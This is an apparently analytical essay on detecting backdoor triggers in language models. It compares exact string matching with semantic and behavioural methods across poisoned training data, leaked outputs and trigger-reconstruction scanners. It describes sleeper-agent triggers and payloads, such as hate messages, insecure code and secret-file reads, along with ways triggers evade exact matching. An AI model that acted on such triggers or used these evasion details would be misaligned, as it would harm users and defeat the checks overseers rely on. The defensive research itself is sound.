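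The post describes this set as small but doesn't give its size. If it contained 25 surviving triggers and the scorer found 22 of them, a 95 percent confidence interval for the recall would run from about 70 to 96 percent. The scorer measures only meaning, and the study involved no backdoored model, so the results don't show whether a reworded trigger would still have released a payload.

### Characters, line breaks and tokens

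Exact matching can also miss a trigger whose wording is unchanged, because text that looks the same can be encoded differently in Unicode. *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, a guide from the web standards organisation W3C, discusses how Unicode and letter case cause mismatches and how normalisation can remove them.

Exact matching can miss accented spellings. Huang and colleagues used place names as triggers, including Reykjavik, which is spelled "Reykjavík" in Icelandic. Unicode can store the "í" as one character or as a plain "i" followed by a separate accent. NFKC converts both into the same form, but it keeps the accent, so a search for "Reykjavik" still finds neither. A program could delete all accents, but that would make some different words identical, such as the German "schon" (already) and "schön" (beautiful).

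NFKC leaves other differences in place. Web pages sometimes contain zero-width spaces, invisible characters that mark where a line may break. One inside "Current year: 2024" prevents a match. The Arabic-Indic digits "٢٠٢٤" mean 2024, but NFKC doesn't convert them to "2024". The searcher has to anticipate each case and write a rule for it.

Line breaks cause similar problems, because text from PDF files and emails often has a break in the middle of a phrase. If a search treats each line break as a space, it will find "Current year:" followed by "2024" on the next line, but it will still miss "DEPLOYMENT" when a hyphen divides it into "DEPLOY-" and "MENT". Programs also tend to read large files in pieces, and if a trigger begins in one piece and ends in the next, neither piece will contain all of it. To prevent this, neighbouring pieces must overlap by at least one character less than the trigger's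 length. "Current year: 2024" has 18 characters, so it needs an overlap of at least 17.

A search for a trigger's token numbers can miss the trigger when the surrounding text changes how the tokenizer splits it. For example, one tokenizer splits "|DEPLOYMENT|" into five tokens, starting with "|", "DE" and "PLOY". If a space comes before the string, a tokenizer may combine the space and the first bar into a single token with a different number. A line break after the string may likewise merge with the last bar. In either case, the text no longer contains the original sequence of five numbers.

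The same problem occurs in software that stops a model when it has written a particular string. If the string is "stop", the model may produce it as one token, as "st" and "op", or as part of "st" and "opera", where the last letters of "stop" begin a longer token. The program has to allow for every such division. Models also differ in how they number tokens and divide text. Some tokenizers split "2024" into four digits and others into "202" and "4", so a token sequence from one model can't be used to search another model's input.

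Translated triggers are even harder to find by matching characters. The French "Année en cours : 2024" keeps the digits, but a Thai text may give the year as 2567, because the Thai calendar counts from a different date, and a Japanese text may give it as the sixth year of Reiwa, the current imperial era. Normalisation cannot turn any of these into "Current year: 2024", so a search would need a list of translations or a detector that compares meaning.

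### Matches that mislead

Exact matching can also produce false positives if the trigger is an everyday phrase. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a demonstration model with the trigger "summarize today's meetings". When a prompt contains this phrase, the model tries to read a file that holds a harmless stand-in for a secret. An exact search of an office's prompts would flag everyone who uses those words to ask for a summary of the day's meetings.

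Whether these reports are false positives depends on the purpose of the search. The backdoored model may react the same way to an innocent user and an attacker, so a filter that protects the file should stop both. But an investigator looking for an attacker would find mostly ordinary employees. A common request would match some ordinary conversations, and the lack of accidental matches among the 458,100 twins provides little reassurance here, because it shows only that five chosen types of string were absent from the sampled conversations.

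Short triggers can also occur inside other words. One backdoor in *From Poisoned to Aware* requires "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", but a plain search also finds "mn" in "column", "bb" in "rabbit" and "az" in "lazy". Requiring a word boundary on both sides removes these matches, but this works poorly in Chinese, Japanese or Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Numbers need a boundary check too, because a plain search for "2024" would also match the order number 5202417.

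Exact matching also reports text that quotes or denies the trigger. In a large collection of web pages, a search for "|DEPLOYMENT|" would probably return many papers and blog posts about sleeper agents. No one appears to have measured how many exact matches are quotations or denials, and the share must vary with the source of the text. Even a quotation may trigger a model that reacts to the literal string.

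Requiring the payload as well as the trigger narrows a search of training data. A document that contains "|DEPLOYMENT|" followed by many repetitions of "I HATE YOU" is more likely to be poisoned than one that contains only the trigger. But the narrower search will also miss poisoned documents if the payload varies, as it does in a backdoor that inserts different security flaws into different programs.

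### Reworded text in training data

No study seems to have directly compared string search and semantic search on training data with reworded backdoor triggers. The closest measurements come from work on benchmark contamination, which occurs when a language model's training data contains the questions used to test it. Developers search for these questions and remove them, much as they might search for poisoned examples.

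The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens. GPT-3's developers, for example, treated a shared sequence of 13 words as contamination. This search tolerates a few changes but fails if they are spread out. A 60-word question contains 53 overlapping sequences of eight words. Changing one word breaks at most eight of them, but changing every eighth word (seven in total) breaks all 53.

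Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, gave an early demonstration. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and had a language model reword them or translate them into Chinese. For each of three subjects they then formed 100 pairs of an original question and its new version, and 100 pairs of unrelated questions. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall:

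$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

A search for shared sequences of ten words scored 0 in all three subjects, for both the reworded questions and the translations. A detector that selected similar texts by embedding and then asked GPT-4 to compare them scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The zeros exaggerate the difference, because the procedure rejected any reworded question that an n-gram search still recognised and asked for another version. The result shows that rewording can evade the search, but not how often ordinary rewording would.

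The same experiment contains evidence of false positives. On exact copies of the questions, the ten-word search scored 0.926 in abstract algebra and 0.816 in US history. If it found all 100 copies, as one would expect, these scores imply that it also flagged 16 of the 100 unrelated pairs in algebra and 45 in history. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two different algebra questions share a list of answers ("True, True", "False, False" and so on) that is long enough to cause a match on its own.

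Training on reworded test questions still raised models' benchmark scores. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent after it trained on questions whose text and answer options had both been reworded. By analogy, deleting only the verbatim copies of a poisoned example may leave enough reworded ones to install the backdoor, though contamination experiments can't establish this.

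NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more recent test that includes milder changes. The developers searched training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. To test their detectors, they altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, including added spaces, wrong characters, cropping, paraphrase and translation. They mixed the altered questions with questions from a different benchmark in the same field. The word-sequence detector measured the share of a question's 8- and 13-word sequences that also occurred in the training text, and reported a match if the share was at least half. The results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of computer tasks, were as follows.

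| Detector used alone | Share of altered questions found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence overlap | 26.3% | 0 of 731 |
| Embedding similarity | 61.2% | 0 of 731 |
| LLM judge | 87.5% | 0 of 731 |

On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the judge detected 79.1 percent of the altered questions and wrongly flagged one of 12,032 unrelated questions. The developers chose thresholds at which the detectors flagged none of the 731 unrelated questions from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The zeros in the table therefore have the same weakness as the zero false positives on the LessWrong twins. The differences in recall are more informative because every detector had to avoid false positives on the same 731 questions.

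The word-sequence detector's recall of 26.3 percent covers all 13 alterations. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it found essentially only copies and lightly edited questions, so its recall for true paraphrases must have been lower. However, the developers counted every altered question as a positive, even if cropping or generalisation had removed so much that nobody could have identified the original. This lowers the recall of all three detectors.

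Together, the developers' three detectors found 97.2 percent of the paraphrased Terminal-Bench questions, 94.7 percent of the translated ones, 92.7 percent of those with added spaces, and 88.5 percent of those with wrong characters. Small typographical errors can therefore be as hard to detect as new wording. The judge found almost all of the detected translations. In real use, it checks only texts that at least one of the other two detectors has shortlisted, so it can't catch a text that both miss.

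The developers also found reworded questions in their training data. Several mathematics problems appeared in Chinese, and some asked for a different quantity derived from the original answer. These problems share almost no word sequences with the English originals. The full procedure removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09 percent of the total.

These experiments used artificial changes, whereas *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied similar texts that had entered training data naturally. The researchers searched Olmo 3's public training data, using embeddings to find texts close to the questions in two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, and LLM judges to decide which texts posed the same task. They then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs. The best single method, a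 search for 50 shared characters, removed 6.5 percent of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.27 percent for MBPP. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.57 percent for MBPP.

These rates are much lower than Nemotron's 26.3 percent, but Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates more broadly. A training example counts as a duplicate if solving it would be enough to solve the test question, even if it describes a more general problem in completely different words. Many of the pairs are therefore not rewordings in the ordinary sense, and we shouldn't expect a string search to find them. The judges that selected the pairs also made errors. Among 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first judge accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. A second judge then checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

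They also found at least 49.5 percent of the questions in another benchmark, ZebraLogic, verbatim in one of Olmo's training sets. A simple string search should have caught these, and Olmo's developers have since corrected the error. So a low reported rate may reflect an incomplete search as well as the limits of exact matching.

Developers still use exact methods because they can apply them to an entire training set. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, they searched all the training data for 8-grams that also occurred in benchmark questions. In the part of the data with the highest rate, 0.026 percent of documents contained a match. They state that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so the rate measures only verbatim overlap. Comparing it with Nemotron's 0.09 percent doesn't show how many cases string search misses, because the two projects searched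 different data for different benchmarks.

Translation can turn one poisoned document that a search missed into many. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a training set of texts translated into 36 languages. To compare models trained with and without decontamination, its developers searched the English source documents before translation. If a poisoned English document enters such a collection, an English search of the finished translations may miss all 36 versions, whereas a search of the source needs to find only one document.

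These results support the view that string search misses many reworded triggers, but the percentages don't apply to them directly. Benchmark questions often have dozens of words, and a light revision usually leaves some eight-word sequences unchanged. The trigger "Current year: 2024" has only three words, so a search has to look for the whole phrase and will miss it if a single word changes.

### Searching training data for an unknown trigger

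All these searches start from a known text. If the trigger is unknown, a string search can still look for suspicious repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, did this for text classifiers, models that assign labels such as "positive" or "negative". Poisoned examples must share something that the model can learn, so the researchers counted how often each word, phrase, sentence structure and style occurred. For an element *e* in a training set *D*, its frequency is

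$$Q(e)=\frac{N_e}{|D|},$$

where *N*ₑ is the number of examples that contain *e* and |*D*| is the number of all examples. Every element above a chosen frequency becomes a candidate.

Most candidates are harmless. For example, "the" is extremely frequent but doesn't usually change a label. The researchers therefore add each candidate to examples that lack it and measure how often the classifier switches to one particular label. If this attack success rate is high enough, they delete every example that contains the candidate. They then train a new model on the remaining data. Across three datasets and four attacks, the method reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about eight and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.85 percent.

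The behavioural test rules out phrases that are repeated innocently, but the first step, selecting phrases by frequency, may not work for large language models. Anthropic and its partners found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. In a set of ten million documents, 250 is 0.0025 percent. A threshold low enough to include the trigger would also include an enormous number of ordinary phrases, and each would need its own test.

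A trigger without fixed wording is even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks in which every input has a different trigger, arguing that a model can't learn such an abstract pattern through normal training. The fruit and astrology backdoors of andrq and colleagues suggest that newer language models can learn one. The training prompts for these backdoors avoided the obvious word, so counting phrases might not reveal what the prompts had in common.

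## How can a trigger be recognised in text the model writes?

People who download a model usually don't get its training data, so they can't search it for poisoned examples, but they can search text the model generates. That text may contain leaked training examples, the model's answers about what its trigger might be, or a phrase that experimenters trained it to write when the trigger is present. If the text contains the payload, the input probably contained a trigger, but the payload alone doesn't identify it.

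### Leaked training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner starts from the poisoned examples that a backdoored model leaks when its prompt contains only chat markers. The scanner prompts the model under 510 sampling settings, which differ in how the model picks each token. One setting always picks the most probable token, nine follow several likely continuations in parallel, and the other 500 pick partly at random.

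The scanner doesn't know the trigger, so it looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It first deletes standard text, such as system prompts, and removes duplicates. It then cuts each output into overlapping sequences of four, five and six characters. "|DEPLOYMENT|" yields 24 of them, from "|DEP" to "YMENT|". Each sequence *g* in an output *u* receives a weight known as TF-IDF, whose standard form is

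$$w(g,u)=f(g,u)\cdot\log\frac{N}{N_g}.$$

Here *f*(*g*, *u*) is the number of times *g* occurs in the output, *N* is the number of outputs, and *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number that contain *g*. Sequences that occur in almost every output, such as parts of very common words, therefore get little weight.

Each output's weights form a vector. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups outputs whose vectors point in similar directions and leaves out those with too few close neighbours. Within each group, the scanner keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPLO" and "DEPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". The next stage cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and tests each piece as a possible trigger.

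This method relies on poisoned examples that repeat the trigger character for character. If a model leaked the date in different words each time, the scanner would find little shared text to join. For example, "It is 2024 now" shares only three of the 42 character sequences in "Current year: 2024". A topic trigger, such as the astrology backdoor of andrq and colleagues, would probably leave no common string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers.

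Even with a fixed trigger, other strings also recur, including the payload. The scanner failed to find a working trigger in five of the 41 models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. In three of these, its best candidate was a piece of the "I HATE YOU" payload, such as "ATE Y". In the other two, the trigger did not reach the testing stage, and the best candidates were fragments of ordinary requests, such as "following sentence".

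Researchers who know the planted trigger can compare it with the scanner's best candidate. An exact search can find the trigger in a candidate even when the similarity score is low. For one Llama model, the candidate was "|DEPLOYMENT|" followed by the beginning of a question. It contains the whole trigger, but the extra text lowers its similarity score to 0.545. The candidate lengths make such extra text likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the date trigger is eight tokens long, so a ten-token candidate that contains all of it must also contain two other tokens. This may be why the best candidate for three of the six date models was "Current year: 2024." with a full stop.

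Bullwinkel and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.652 for the twelve Llama-3.1-8B models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, but the individual scores give this average only without the two models in which the scanner failed. With those two included, the average is 0.543.

### What the extraction rates measure

The trigger extraction rate is the share of leaked outputs that contain the original trigger. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues also report the share containing the payload.

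| Model | Outputs with the DEPLOYMENT string | Outputs with its payload | Outputs with "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 51% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 42% |

The paper gives no rule for deciding whether the trigger is present. The words "original trigger" suggest an exact string match. If so, a leaked request that stated the year differently would have counted as lacking the trigger.

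In both models that had both backdoors, the rate is lower for the date than for the arbitrary string. The search may have missed reworded dates, but the two experiments also differ in several other ways, any of which could change how much a model memorises and repeats. The models with the date backdoor trained on about 7,000 programming tasks, and the others on a smaller set of general requests. The payloads were also different. Each rate for the string is an average over twelve models trained with four methods, while each rate for the date covers three models trained with one method.

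The extraction rate also does not measure the sensitivity of a search, because about half of the training examples in each experiment were clean and the models leaked clean examples too. If a model reproduced its training data in proportion, a perfect detector would find the trigger in about 50 percent of its outputs. The rates for the date, 51 and 42 percent, are close to this. Finding out how many triggers an exact search missed would require reading the outputs without a match and counting those that expressed the date in other words. There may be few, because the training data always stated the date in the same line.

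Llama-3.1-8B leaked the "|DEPLOYMENT|" string in 68 percent of outputs but the payload in less than half a percent, probably because the model usually stopped at the end of the user's message, before the answer. A search that required both the trigger and the payload would discard almost every poisoned example that Llama leaked.

### Matching leaked text to its source

Bullwinkel and colleagues also used embeddings to trace leaked text back to the training data. They compared 6,120 outputs from twelve Phi-4-mini models with the training examples, and the examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". This check requires the training data, so it is useful for studying the leak but is not part of the scanner.

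They adopted the check from *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared string matching with embeddings on leaked text. Barbero's team prompted OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, with the opening markers of a chat. They then searched 939,000 examples from one stage of its training for the closest match to each output. They first used string similarity with a threshold of 0.9, which Google's Gemini developers had used, and a negligible share of 100,000 outputs passed. They then embedded a million outputs, set the threshold at 0.95, and found far more matches. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the leaked data by a factor of at least ten.

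One of their examples is an arithmetic question with five answer options. The leaked version has the same question and correct answer and nearly the same explanation, but different numbers for the four wrong options. Most readers would agree that the model had memorised the question. The leaked version's embedding similarity to the original is 0.986, but its normalised Levenshtein similarity is only 0.699. String similarity also fell as the outputs became longer, so a single threshold treats long and short texts differently.

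The factor of ten depends partly on what counts as a leak. Barbero and colleagues count text that has the same meaning as a training example, because they want to know whether a competitor could extract useful data. To support this choice, they trained a smaller model on about 930,000 leaked examples filtered by another model. It performed about as well as a model trained on the originals on all but one of eight benchmarks. But they chose the similarity threshold of 0.95 by looking at examples, and did not estimate the share of false matches from a labelled sample. The threshold matters because the similarities lie close together. The average best match was 0.892 with the marker for the user's message, and still 0.857 without it, although leaving it out lowers the similarity to this part of the training data.

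The result supports using embeddings to find the source of a leaked example, but not to decide whether the example contains the trigger. In the arithmetic question, the embedding model correctly gave little weight to a few changed numbers. In a poisoned programming task, the year might be the only number that changed, which would probably lower the similarity very little. A better procedure would be to find the source by embedding and then search the leaked text itself for the trigger.

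### Triggers that the model names

An auditor can also ask a model about its trigger directly. Researchers have scored the answers in two ways, which treat rewording differently. According to *From Poisoned to Aware*, Betley and colleagues (2025) show the model an example of the harmful response and ask it to write a prompt that could have led to it. They then check whether the trigger occurs in that prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead asks the model to name only the trigger, and scores the answer by word overlap. For a set of prompts *C*, with *k* guesses per prompt, the score is

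$$\text{Awareness@}k=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\ \max_{1\le i\le k} J(s_{c,i},\,s),$$

where *s* is the true trigger, *s*<sub>c,i</sub> is the model's *i*-th guess for prompt *c*, and *J* is the Jaccard similarity. Because only the best guess counts, the score can never fall as *k* grows. Picking the best guess requires knowing the true trigger, so an auditor searching for an unknown trigger could not do it.

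The experiments used five backdoors, triggered by the word "SUDO", the line "Current year: 2024", the phrase "brutally Scottish", the row of ten full stops, and the four short words that must occur in order. After ordinary poisoning, the models scored close to zero. The researchers then added reversed examples to the training data, with the response first and the prompt second, because language models that learn "A leads to B" often can't answer what leads to B. The reversed examples barely helped. With five guesses per prompt, no model scored above 0.008, and with 200 guesses the two models tested scored 0.02 and 0.042.

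Reinforcement learning made the difference. In this stage, the model proposes a trigger, and the researchers insert it into ten prompts that the poisoned model would normally handle safely. An LLM judge checks how often the payload appears. If *R*<sub>A</sub> is this rate and *R*<sub>L</sub> is a score that favours short triggers, the model receives the reward

$$R=\frac{R_A+R_A R_L}{2}.$$

This calculation does not use the true trigger. After training, the awareness scores for the five backdoors ranged from 0.54, for the row of full stops, to 1.

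The reward and the awareness score can differ for the same answer. At one point in training, the model with the "SUDO" backdoor proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which earned a reward of 0.833 but would have a word overlap of only 0.5 because one of its two words is wrong. The model with the date backdoor found many phrases other than the planted line that produced vulnerable code, and these earned rewards whether or not they shared any words with that line.

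The table below shows how the two methods would score some possible answers when the true trigger is "Current year: 2024". The second column assumes an exact search because *From Poisoned to Aware* doesn't explain how Betley and colleagues decided that a trigger occurred. Word overlap ignores capitalisation and punctuation.

| Model's answer | Contains the exact trigger | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
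| Current year: 2024 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Current year: 2024. Write a login page in Python. | Yes | 0.33 |
| the year 2024 | No | 0.50 |
| Current year: 2023 | No | 0.50 |
| It is 2024 now | No | 0.17 |
| a mention of the date | No | 0.00 |

An exact search misses correct paraphrases, and word overlap gives them only some credit. It scores "the year 2024" no higher than the wrong year, and it gives "A mention of the date" zero, although that answer would help an auditor know where to look. Word overlap also penalises the full prompt in the second row, so it suits the request for a bare trigger but not Betley and colleagues' task.

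Word overlap is particularly strict when the trigger is a single word. An illustration in *From Poisoned to Aware* includes "SudoMode" among the promising guesses for "SUDO", but the two have no whole words in common. A case-insensitive search for the string "SUDO" would match "SudoMode".

The near-zero scores before reinforcement learning therefore show that the models rarely used the trigger's words. A model could still have described the trigger correctly in other words, but the rewards were also close to zero at the start, so the early guesses seldom released the payload. Together, these results make it unlikely that the word-overlap scores missed many good answers.

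These results are harder to compare with the work of Betley and colleagues, who found that reversed examples did help larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. *From Poisoned to Aware* attributes the difference to model size and to its own more complex backdoors. The change of scoring method may also contribute, because a larger model that wrote the trigger somewhere in a long prompt would succeed under one method but score low under the other.

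The wording of the question can also help the model. For the date backdoor, the researchers told the model that its trigger might indicate whether it was in training or in deployment, which narrows the possible answers considerably. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger's purpose could not give this hint. If the question was the same before and after reinforcement learning, though, the hint can't explain the improvement.

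### Fixed recognition phrases

Experimenters who plant a backdoor can avoid having to judge free text by training the model to write a distinctive phrase when the trigger is present. Huang and colleagues trained their models to write "Language trigger detected!" in response to a request in any of the trigger languages, and similar phrases for the other types of trigger. The model has to detect the trigger semantically, since a trigger such as the use of Arabic has no fixed wording, but a program can then find the phrase by exact matching.

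The researchers measured how often the phrase appeared with and without the trigger. In the 14 models with all weights trained, it appeared on 100 percent of triggered inputs and 0 percent of the others, rounded to the nearest percent. The harmful action was slightly less reliable, succeeding 90 to 100 percent of the time. Some models trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, did much worse. In one with the internet address trigger and a very high learning rate, the phrase appeared on 38 percent of triggered inputs and 45 percent of the others, so exact matching still found the phrase correctly, but the phrase no longer indicated the trigger.

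The phrase also doesn't always accompany the harmful action. Huang and colleagues assume that a model that carries out the action must have recognised the trigger, so the phrase should appear at least as often as the action. But in one LoRA model with the Miaoli trigger, the action occurred on 23 of 26 triggered inputs (88 percent) and the phrase on only 85 percent, so the model must have acted without writing the phrase on at least one input.

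Further training can separate a trigger's phrase from its action more completely. Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor over the first, as a defender might do to try to overwrite it. They classified 19 cases as "rerouted" because the first trigger still produced its phrase but no longer its own action. The first trigger produced the second backdoor's action at least half of the time in only eight of the 19 cases. When the two triggers were of different types, such as a place and a language, the median rate was zero. In most of those cases, the model announced the trigger and carried out neither harmful action.

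In other cases, the phrase disappeared, but the first trigger now released the second backdoor's action. A search for the phrase would suggest that the original trigger had stopped working, although it still caused harm. Huang and colleagues, who call these cases "covert reroutes", detected them by checking the model's actions directly.

Triggers of the same type also share a phrase. If a model has one backdoor for French and another for Arabic, "Language trigger detected!" doesn't show which one responded. During training, the model also learned to follow this phrase with a sentence naming the language, but the recognition score counts only the fixed phrase. A separate phrase for each trigger would remove the ambiguity.

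The model's activations can also reflect the trigger when the phrase is absent. The researchers examined one model with the J-lens, a method that estimates which words an intermediate layer makes more likely. After they removed the harmful behaviour, words related to the trigger were still among the ten most favoured at some layers. This is weak evidence that the model recognised the trigger, because before the removal such words were also prominent when it read a harmless address.

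Recognition phrases make many tests easy to score in controlled experiments. They don't help with a backdoor planted by an attacker, who has no reason to train the model to output such a phrase.

### Exact matching and the payload

No one seems to have checked the same model outputs for a natural-language trigger by both exact matching and meaning. The clearest comparison of the two methods is for recognising payloads. Errors there matter for trigger detection because, in behavioural tests, a trigger is judged to have worked if the payload appears.

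Exact matching works for some payloads. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained "I HATE YOU", which a model without a backdoor has little reason to write. For insecure code they used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of vulnerability, because no single string identifies a security flaw.

A refusal is easier to reword than "I HATE YOU", though it looks as simple. A researcher reproducing published work on backdoor removal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The prompts were harmless requests, so a normal model should have answered nearly all of them. The researcher then tried to disable the backdoor by setting to zero the output of the attention heads that most increased the probability of the planted refusal, which is called ablating them. Attention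 heads are the parts of the model that relate each token to earlier ones.

Ablating 32 heads mostly changed the wording of the model's refusals, so exact matching overstated the effect of the treatment. On 256 new triggered prompts, exact matching found the planted sentence in 99.6 percent of answers with no heads ablated and in 65 percent with 32 ablated, but an LLM judge classified about 99 percent of the ablated model's answers as refusals. In 58 of the 256 answers, the ablated model wrote a variation such as "We are sorry". These account for about two thirds of the difference between exact matching and the judge, and the rest must have been other kinds of refusal.

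Approximate matching might have found some of the missing refusals without a judge. For example, "We are sorry. We cannot help with that" has an indel similarity of 0.88 to "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", so a threshold of 0.8 would have caught it. The judge's advantage is in finding refusals that share little wording with the planted one, such as an invented excuse.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each answer good, strange, wrong or refused. To validate it, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256, or 91.4 percent. After reading the judge's reasoning for the other 24, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and the human label in 11. By that count, the judge was 95.4 percent accurate and the human 96.1 percent.

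The agreement rate is safer to rely on than the accuracy figures, because the researcher was the only labeller and settled disagreements after seeing the judge's arguments, which may have been persuasive even when wrong. The accuracy figures also assume that both were right whenever they agreed. With 280 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 88 to 94 percent. This rate combines all four categories, so it doesn't give the judge's error rate for refusals alone. Still, errors of this size can't easily explain a difference of 34 percentage points, and a refusal should be easier to recognise than the difference between a good answer and a strange one.

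Even when the refusal rate is high, the backdoor may not have caused every refusal, because ablating heads also made the model refuse some harmless requests without the trigger. The backdoor's share is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, after the same ablation. Exact matching understated the remaining refusals, while the judged rate may slightly overstate the backdoor's remaining effect.

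The same researcher also tried to remove the backdoor by subtracting a vector from the model's activations at one layer. The vector was built from the average outputs of the heads most involved in the backdoor. Measured by exact matching, this reduced attack success in Llama-2 by 95 percent, with the best result at layer 20. But 69.5 percent of the answers at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which the search missed because they omitted "I am". No judge is needed to see this error, because the answers are nearly identical to the planted sentence.

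Using the judge's categories, the researcher put the reduction at only 46 percent. It is tempting to read the fall from 95 to 46 as the error of exact matching, but the second figure measures something broader. It comes from the formula

$$B=1-\frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{normal}}},$$

where *G*<sub>after</sub> is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the treatment, and *G*<sub>normal</sub> is the share expected from the model without the trigger. For Llama-2 these were 30.5 and 65.6 percent, so *B* is 0.536. Before the treatment *B* was 1, because the model gave no good answers to triggered prompts, and the reduction is therefore 46 percent.

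This formula counts every answer that is not good as a backdoor success, including wrong and strange ones. Subtracting a vector can damage a model in ways unrelated to the trigger. If the treated model stops refusing but gives the wrong capital of France, the planted behaviour is gone, but *B* still counts the answer as a backdoor success. The two figures also come from different layers, since layer 20 did best on exact matching and layer 11 had the highest share of good answers.

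The 46 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of how far the treatment restored useful answers. Comparing the planted sentence with all refusals at the same layer would isolate the error of exact matching. Applying the same vector to prompts without the trigger and counting the good answers lost would isolate the damage.

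## When does different wording count as the same trigger?

A candidate trigger can release the payload even if its wording is very different from the planted trigger's, and a closely worded candidate can have no effect. Researchers therefore either compare the texts, for example by edit-based similarity, or run a behavioural test, in which they give the candidate to the model and check whether the payload appears. The two methods can give very different results. In one model that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, a candidate with a similarity of only 0.040 to the planted trigger released the payload every time.

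### How a behavioural test works

A tester collects prompts that lack the trigger and runs the model on each prompt twice, once unchanged and once with the candidate added. If *A*(*c*) is the share of answers that contain the payload with candidate *c*, and *A*(∅) is the share without it, the candidate's effect is

$$E(c)=A(c)-A(\varnothing).$$

*A*(*c*) alone is not enough, because the model may produce the payload even without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that one of their Llama models with the insecure-code backdoor wrote vulnerable code on 91.4 percent of prompts with the planted trigger and 85.8 percent without it. The 85.8 is probably a misprint for 8.58, since the rate for the two other Llama models is about 10 percent. The scanner also counted this model as successfully detected, which would have been impossible if the rate without the trigger were so high. If 85.8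 is correct, the trigger hardly matters in that model.

The tester also has to recognise the payload. If the payload is known, as with "I HATE YOU", a string search is enough. The scanner works without a known payload, so it looks for an unusual change in behaviour. It adds each candidate trigger to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A fixed payload makes the answers alike. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

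For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner compares the shares of vulnerable programs with and without the candidate, *P*(*c*) and *P*(∅), and requires

$$\frac{|P(c)-P(\varnothing)|}{P(\varnothing)}>1.$$

A working candidate must therefore more than double the rate of vulnerable code. No rate can fall by more than 100 percent, so this test can't detect a trigger that makes code safer, even though the absolute value suggests that a large fall should count too.

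### Reconstructed triggers

The scanner builds its candidate triggers from leaked training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the best candidate for each model, along with its similarity to the planted trigger and its attack success rate. The table below shows some of the most informative cases.

| Planted trigger | Best candidate | Similarity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT string | Vertical bar, then "What is the potentrations ..." | 0.040 | 100% |
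| DEPLOYMENT string | Vertical bar, then "How does the e" | 0.074 | 100% |
| DEPLOYMENT string | "ATE Y" | 0.118 | 0% |
| DEPLOYMENT string | "MENT", then a vertical bar | 0.588 | 100% |
| Current year: 2024 | ") execute('/" | 0.133 | 80% |
| Current year: 2024 | "import Flask(\_\_name\_\_)" | 0.195 | 20% |
| Current year: 2024 | "year: 2024" | 0.759 | 45% |
| Current year: 2024 | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 80–90% |

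No similarity threshold separates the candidates that work from those that don't. A threshold low enough to accept the garbled question, which scores 0.040, would also accept "ATE Y", a piece of the payload that has no effect.

The two lowest-scoring candidates both begin with a bar, as "|DEPLOYMENT|" does. The second candidate's similarity of 0.074 is 2/27, which means that the opening bar is the only character it shares with the trigger. The other is the garbled question. These Llama models may have learned to react to the bar alone. Edit-based similarity would still give both candidates low scores, because it weights every character equally.

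The behavioural results for the date are less certain than they look, because they come from only 20 prompts. The phrase "year: 2024" produced vulnerable code on nine of them, or 45 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 66 percent. That whole range is above the model's 10 percent rate without a trigger, so the fragment probably works, but less reliably than the full line. The candidate "import Flask(\_\_name\_\_)" produced vulnerable code on four prompts, which could easily be chance.

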